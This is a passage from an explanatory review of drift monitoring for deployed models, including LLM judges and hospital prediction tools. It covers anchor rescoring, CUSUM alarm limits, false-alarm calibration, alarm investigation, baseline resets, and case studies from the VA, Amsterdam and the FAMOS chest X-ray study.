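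*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking the judge against anchors, which are stored answers that people have already labelled. The judge rescores the anchors at regular intervals, and a separate e-process tests whether its scores have moved away from the human labels. Because the answers and labels stay fixed, any such movement must come from a change in the judge.

A small set of anchors can be enough for this check. When Kaplan scored 600 replies twice with the same classifier, 98.5% of the labels matched. With 200 anchors and a judge that consistent, about three labels would differ by chance. The number marked wrong would typically change by only one or two, so a rise from 20 to 30 would stand out.

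If the main chart and the anchor chart both raise an alarm, the team should score stored answers from before and after the alarm with the same version of the judge. Any remaining difference comes from the model or the users. The team should also do this when only the anchor chart raises an alarm, because a change in the judge may be cancelling out a change in the model.

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be better than the model it grades, because its biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. They do cancel when the model's behaviour has not changed, but they can make a real change look smaller. Kaplan's classifier caught only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 7.7% to 15.4%. An alarm limit set for the full ten points could miss it.

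Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor at the US retailer Target that tries to detect changes in both the judge and the product. Every four hours, a judge rates recommended products from 1 to 10. The system warns staff if the average rating falls 1.5 points below the previous week's, or if the past week's average is 1 point below that of the past 30 days. The team chose these limits by hand and has not yet measured their false-alarm rate or delay.

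The second limit would miss a slow decline, because the 30-day average falls too. If ratings dropped steadily by half a point a week, the weekly average would be only about 0.8 points below the 30-day average. Ratings could fall by two points in a month without triggering either limit, although a separate check on the share of very low ratings might catch the decline. A fixed baseline would avoid this problem. Nesen and colleagues intend their checks to complement regular rescoring of a fixed set.

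Anchors can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the cases change, for example after users start asking about a new product. Detecting this takes new human labels. The system in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) sends about 300 recent items a week to human reviewers and favours newer products, where drift is most likely. If people and the judge normally agree on 90% of items, the agreement rate in a simple random sample of 300 has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a fall to 85% would usually be visible within a week or two. Because this sample includes more new products, the team has to weight the results to estimate agreement across all traffic.

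## Testing a monitor before use and responding to its alarms

Before a monitor goes live, a team can use its own past data to estimate the false-alarm rate and delay that Target has not yet measured.

### Tests on past data

The simplest test replays past data in time order through the software that will run the monitor. Each outcome should enter on the day the hospital learned of it, and each score should come from the model version in use at the time. A replay can reveal practical faults, such as missing days and duplicate records, but it gives a poor estimate of the average run length (ARL). Even if the true ARL were four months, there would be a 5% chance of a year without a false alarm, so one such year can't confirm an ARL of two years.

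To estimate the ARL, the team needs many more years of data without a change than it has. It can simulate them by drawing blocks of consecutive days from a period it believes was unchanged and joining them into long streams. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does this with overlapping blocks of a fixed length, then raises or lowers the limit until the simulated ARL matches the target. It chooses the block length by lengthening the blocks until the error in the stream's autocorrelation (the correlation between successive values) stops falling. A hospital should also use blocks of whole weeks that start on the same weekday, so that the streams keep the weekly cycle. The team could instead fit a time-series model and calculate the limit from that, but *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) found that the block method gave more accurate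 limits when the fitted model described the data imperfectly.

For each simulated run, the team should estimate the baseline from one new resample and run the chart on another, to allow for errors in the baseline. It is also worth reporting the share of runs with a false alarm within the first month and within the first year, since the ARL can hide early false alarms.

In the next test, the team inserts changes of known size into real outcome data. To raise the miss rate from 20% to 30%, for example, it marks one in eight of the flagged readmitted patients as missed. It should try several sizes, sudden and gradual changes, and many start dates. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) inserts drift of a chosen strength and length at random points in each hospital's data, then adds missing values to imitate sparse records. The paper assumes that the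 original data contain no drift. A team should check this, because otherwise it could mistake detection of an existing change for detection of the inserted one.

Each run also needs a copy without the inserted change. Singh measured detection as the share of days with an alarm after drift began. A detector that raises an alarm every day gets a perfect score on that measure, and PSI with batches of 50 raised an alarm every day even on unchanged data.

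Removing a laboratory feed or changing a unit of measurement, then rerunning the model, tests the whole system, whereas altering the outcomes tests only the chart. Inserted faults are still simpler than real ones. *LEAD-Drift* (2026), which tests a monitor for operational networks, warns that synthetic drift can't reproduce overlapping incidents or kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. The monitor will therefore probably take longer to detect real faults than it does in these tests.

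The team should repeat the tests for every group that has its own chart, using the real label lag. Each test has to last longer than the lag plus the expected delay, which the one-month test by Lafrance and colleagues did not. Each hospital also needs its own tests, because the KAISEN limits did not transfer even between simulated cohorts.

### Why average delay can mislead

Many studies report the average detection delay for only the changes that a monitor detected. This makes a monitor with a strict limit look faster than it is, because the average excludes the changes it would have taken longest to detect.

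Suppose the hospital compares two alarm limits by inserting 100 rises to 25% and 100 rises to 40% in the small group's miss rate, and following each for 60 days of outcomes. A limit of 35 points gives an ARL of about two years, and a limit of 56 points gives about 40 years.

| Result | Limit 35 | Limit 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 25% detected | 64 | 24 |
| Rises to 40% detected | 100 | 100 |
| Average delay of detected changes | 17 days | 18 days |
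| Average delay, counting undetected changes as 60 days | 24 days | 34 days |

Without the 60-day cut-off, the strict limit would take 146 days on average to detect a rise to 25%, and the looser one 59 days. The cut-off makes them look equally fast in the third row.

It is better to report, for each size of change, the share of changes detected within set times, such as 7, 30 and 60 days. The median delay also works if the delay for an undetected change is counted as longer than the test. For a hospital, the most useful figure may be the number of extra patients missed before the alarm, or before the end of the test if there is no alarm. Runs with a false alarm before the change should be counted separately.

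### Limits with a constant false-alarm rate

Delays are comparable only between monitors with the same ARL, and many monitors don't have the ARL that their designers intended. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) addresses this mismatch for monitors that compare the latest W observations with a reference sample.

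The usual method sets the limit so that the first full window has, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. The second window shares all but one of its observations with the first. If the first raised no alarm, the second is therefore less likely to, so the false-alarm rate falls to some unknown lower level. Cobb and colleagues keep it constant as follows:

1. Split the reference data at random into a large reference sample and a short stream of 2W − 1 observations. Repeat this thousands of times.
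2. For the first full window, set the limit so that 1 in 1,000 of the simulated streams exceeds it.
3. Discard those streams and set the limit for the next window using the rest.
4. After W windows, keep the last limit for good, because every later window shares its observations with earlier windows in the same way.

An alarm then has the same chance of being false on any day when nothing has changed, however long the monitor has been running.

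In Cobb and colleagues' tests with windows of 25 observations and target ARLs from 128 to 1,024, the actual ARL was within about 1% of the target on average. Two existing methods were off by about 19% to 25%. With all detectors set to the same ARL, those with constant-rate limits detected changes at least as fast as the others. On tissue scans with a target ARL of 5,000, the actual ARL was 4,949, and the monitor detected a switch to scans from a new hospital after 53 scans on average.

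These are good results for independent data. The method shuffles individual observations, which destroys any correlation over time, so a hospital with clustered misses would still need to shuffle blocks of consecutive observations. The 1% error is also an average over 100 reference samples, and a team has only one, which may be unrepresentative.

### Investigating an alarm

An investigation should start with the data pipeline, because faults there are common and quick to check for. The team can compare record counts, duplicates, missing values, delays and units with those of the baseline period, then confirm the model version and the cut-off.

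In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. The models and their cut-offs stayed the same, but calibration got worse in all four, often before any visible change in how well they ranked patients. Changes in the availability and timing of data were more strongly linked to the decline than changes in the patients. Missing inputs and late data also gave earlier warning than outcomes. The study had only four systems and no experiment, so it can't prove that data problems caused the decline, but it supports checking for them first.

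If the cause of an alarm isn't obvious, Feng and colleagues suggest drawing a cause-and-effect (fishbone) diagram. The drop in performance is at the head, and the branches group possible causes, such as changes in the outcome, in the inputs from one device, or in the relation between inputs and outcome. The inputs that most influence the model's output deserve the closest scrutiny.

Knowing when a change began narrows the search for its cause, because the team can compare the date with records of software releases and new guidelines. The last time the CUSUM was at zero before the alarm gives a single date with no margin of error. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* describes a method that gives a set of plausible dates and works with any detector. The method tests every possible date up to the alarm and rejects a date if the data just before it already look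 changed, or if the data just after it still look like the baseline. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm came about 13 observations after the change. The 90% sets held nine or ten candidate times and included the true one in about 91% of cases. In a separate comparison, the new method's sets included the true time in about 90% of cases, compared with 77% to 84% for an older method based on the CUSUM's zeros.

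These percentages apply only when the change came before the alarm. In two of the comparisons, many runs had a false alarm before the change at observation 500. With those runs counted, the new method's sets contained the true change point only 51% to 55% of the time. A narrow range of dates is therefore not evidence that the alarm is real.

Next, the team should find out whether the patients or the model changed. If rescoring stored cases gives the same scores as before, the model is unchanged. The team can then compare miss rates within each kind of patient. Suppose the overall miss rate has risen from 20% to 24%. At baseline, 75% of readmitted patients had been emergency admissions, with a miss rate of 15%, and the rest had come for planned care, with a miss rate of 35%. If planned patients now make up 45% of readmitted patients and both miss rates are the same as before, the change in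 patients explains the whole rise. If the mix is the same but the rates are 19% and 39%, the model now performs worse for both kinds of patient. This comparison can only account for patient differences that the hospital has recorded.

The team should also check the direction of the change, since an improvement set off the alarm on the AI scribe's notes. For PITMonitor, Farran suggests looking at the histogram of recent PIT values.

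### Choosing a response

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses, depending on the level of risk. If the change is within the tolerance or probably temporary, the team can keep monitoring and set a date for the next decision. If patients may be coming to serious harm, the team should stop using the model, at least for the affected group, without waiting to find the cause.

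Recalibration maps the old scores to new ones and needs little data. It suits a model that still ranks patients well but gives risks that are too high or too low. If the readmission model's scores have all drifted down and it flags 235 patients a day instead of 250, recalibration or a lower cut-off can restore the number of flags. If the model is flagging the wrong people, it needs retraining, because a lower cut-off would catch more readmissions only by flagging more patients.

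Feng and colleagues warn that every update can make a model worse. Retraining on recent data alone can erase what the model learned from older cases, while retraining on everything can make it slow to adapt. An update that improves average performance may still harm a subgroup. Before switching to a new version, the team should test it separately for each group, on recent cases it wasn't trained on.

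IHI, the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement, advises matching the intensity of monitoring to the risk of the tool. A team can also grade the alarms within one chart, with a low limit for a warning and a high one for a full investigation. For the small group, a warning limit with an ARL of two months would gain the ten days calculated earlier, but would also cause about six false warnings a year. That fits the false-alarm budget only if a warning leads to a quick check of the data pipeline instead of a full investigation.

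### Restarting the chart or setting a new baseline

After an alarm the chart needs a restart, or it may stay above the limit and give no further information. What the team found determines how to restart it:

- **No cause found:** restart at zero with the same baseline and limit. One false alarm is no reason to raise the limit.
- **Fault repaired:** restart at half the limit, using only patients whom the model scored after the repair.
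- **Lasting change that the hospital accepts:** set a new baseline from data after the change.
- **New model version:** set a new baseline, but compare it with the original one as well.

The whole hospital needs 67 days, plus the 30-day lag, to collect 10,000 readmitted patients for a new baseline. The small group needs 133 days to collect just 1,000, which still leaves a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. In the meantime, the team can chart the group's miss rate against a fixed maximum.

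Resetting the baseline often can hide a slow decline in performance. Suppose the hospital's miss rate rises by half a percentage point a month. With the original baseline, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about four months of outcomes on average, when the miss rate is about 22%. If the team resets the baseline every month to the previous month's miss rate, each month's rate is only about half a point above the baseline. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM would then raise an alarm about every ten months, compared with every 18 months if the miss rate were steady. After two years, the miss rate would be 32%, and the team would have had about two alarms that looked like isolated false alarms.

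A team can use a recent baseline to detect sudden changes if it also keeps a second chart with the original baseline. It should record who approved each baseline reset and add up the changes accepted so far. Once the total exceeds the tolerance, another reset should require the same decision as keeping a faulty model in use.

### Three health-care systems

In a national sample of US hospitals cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did so without continuous drift detection. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited.

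Three studies are detailed enough to compare. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) monitored an Amsterdam tool that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a monitor for two commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts.

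| System | Alarm limit set in advance | Finding | Delay | Fairness measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA risk algorithm | No | Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% | Over five years from the first clear fall to publication | No |
| Amsterdam blood-culture tool | No | No alarm on model performance; admission rate fell | Unknown, as no decline was confirmed | No |
| Chest X-ray readers | Yes, by simulation | Four alarms on the models' outputs | Unknown, as no change was confirmed | No |

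The VA study covered more than 5 million patients a year and compared the algorithm's scores from December 2016 to December 2020 with later outcomes. Precision fell, which meant 18,288 more false positives in the last year than in the first. Overall accuracy barely changed, because most patients have no event and the algorithm correctly doesn't flag them.

Despite the drop in precision, the algorithm found high-risk patients about as well as before. It flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores, and it caught about 48% of true cases in both the first year and the last. But the share of patients with an event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. With the same share of patients flagged and fewer events to find, precision had to fall, and this accounts for nearly all of the drop. A chart of the miss rate would not have raised an alarm. Recalibration wouldn't help, because it leaves the patients' ranking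 unchanged, and Kolla and colleagues note that it may not suit a score based on ranks.

The measured drop in precision also depended on the baseline. Precision fell by 4 points from 2016 but by only 1.4 from 2019. The largest drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, which is between the study's separate pre-pandemic and pandemic periods. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores were complete by March 2020, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the main cause. With about 550,000 flagged patients a year, even a simple chart with a limit set in advance would have detected the drop as soon as those outcomes arrived.

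The Amsterdam tool had the opposite problem, too little data. It ran for a year hidden from doctors, so its predictions couldn't affect treatment. Schinkel and colleagues made monthly control charts for 3,035 visits and calculated the limits from the same year's data, so a year of poor or erratic performance would have widened the limits. They conclude that the tool is robust to a changing environment, but the charts could have missed a substantial decline. With about 34 positive cultures a month, the monthly AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, and it ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. By a rough calculation, a lasting fall from 0.78 to 0.70 would take about ten months to cross a three-sigma limit.

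The FAMOS study replayed old X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. For each finding that a reader can report, one CUSUM chart tested for a doubling in the odds of a positive result and another for a halving, after adjusting for age and sex. The study used 5,000 simulated runs per finding to set each chart's false-alarm probability at about 5%, but did not correct for the number of charts. If each product had 20 findings, there would be 80 charts and an average of four false alarms. The study observed four alarms. Neither vendor updated its model during the study, and without true diagnoses nobody can tell whether any of the alarms was real.

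The study's image-quality check starts from roughly the most unusual tenth of the images, so it will always flag slightly fewer than 10% of the images used to set it. It flagged 78 of 898. Most of these did have a problem, such as poor positioning, so the check can find images worth reviewing, but the count doesn't show whether quality is getting worse.

FAMOS also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's results. At the second site, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% with each session, although no single reader crossed a control limit. This could mean that readers were trusting the AI too much or had learned when it was right. The software deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it from the second site, so they could not analyse that site's images or model outputs. For the readmission model, a 30-day retention period would delete each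 patient's inputs and score just as the outcome became known.
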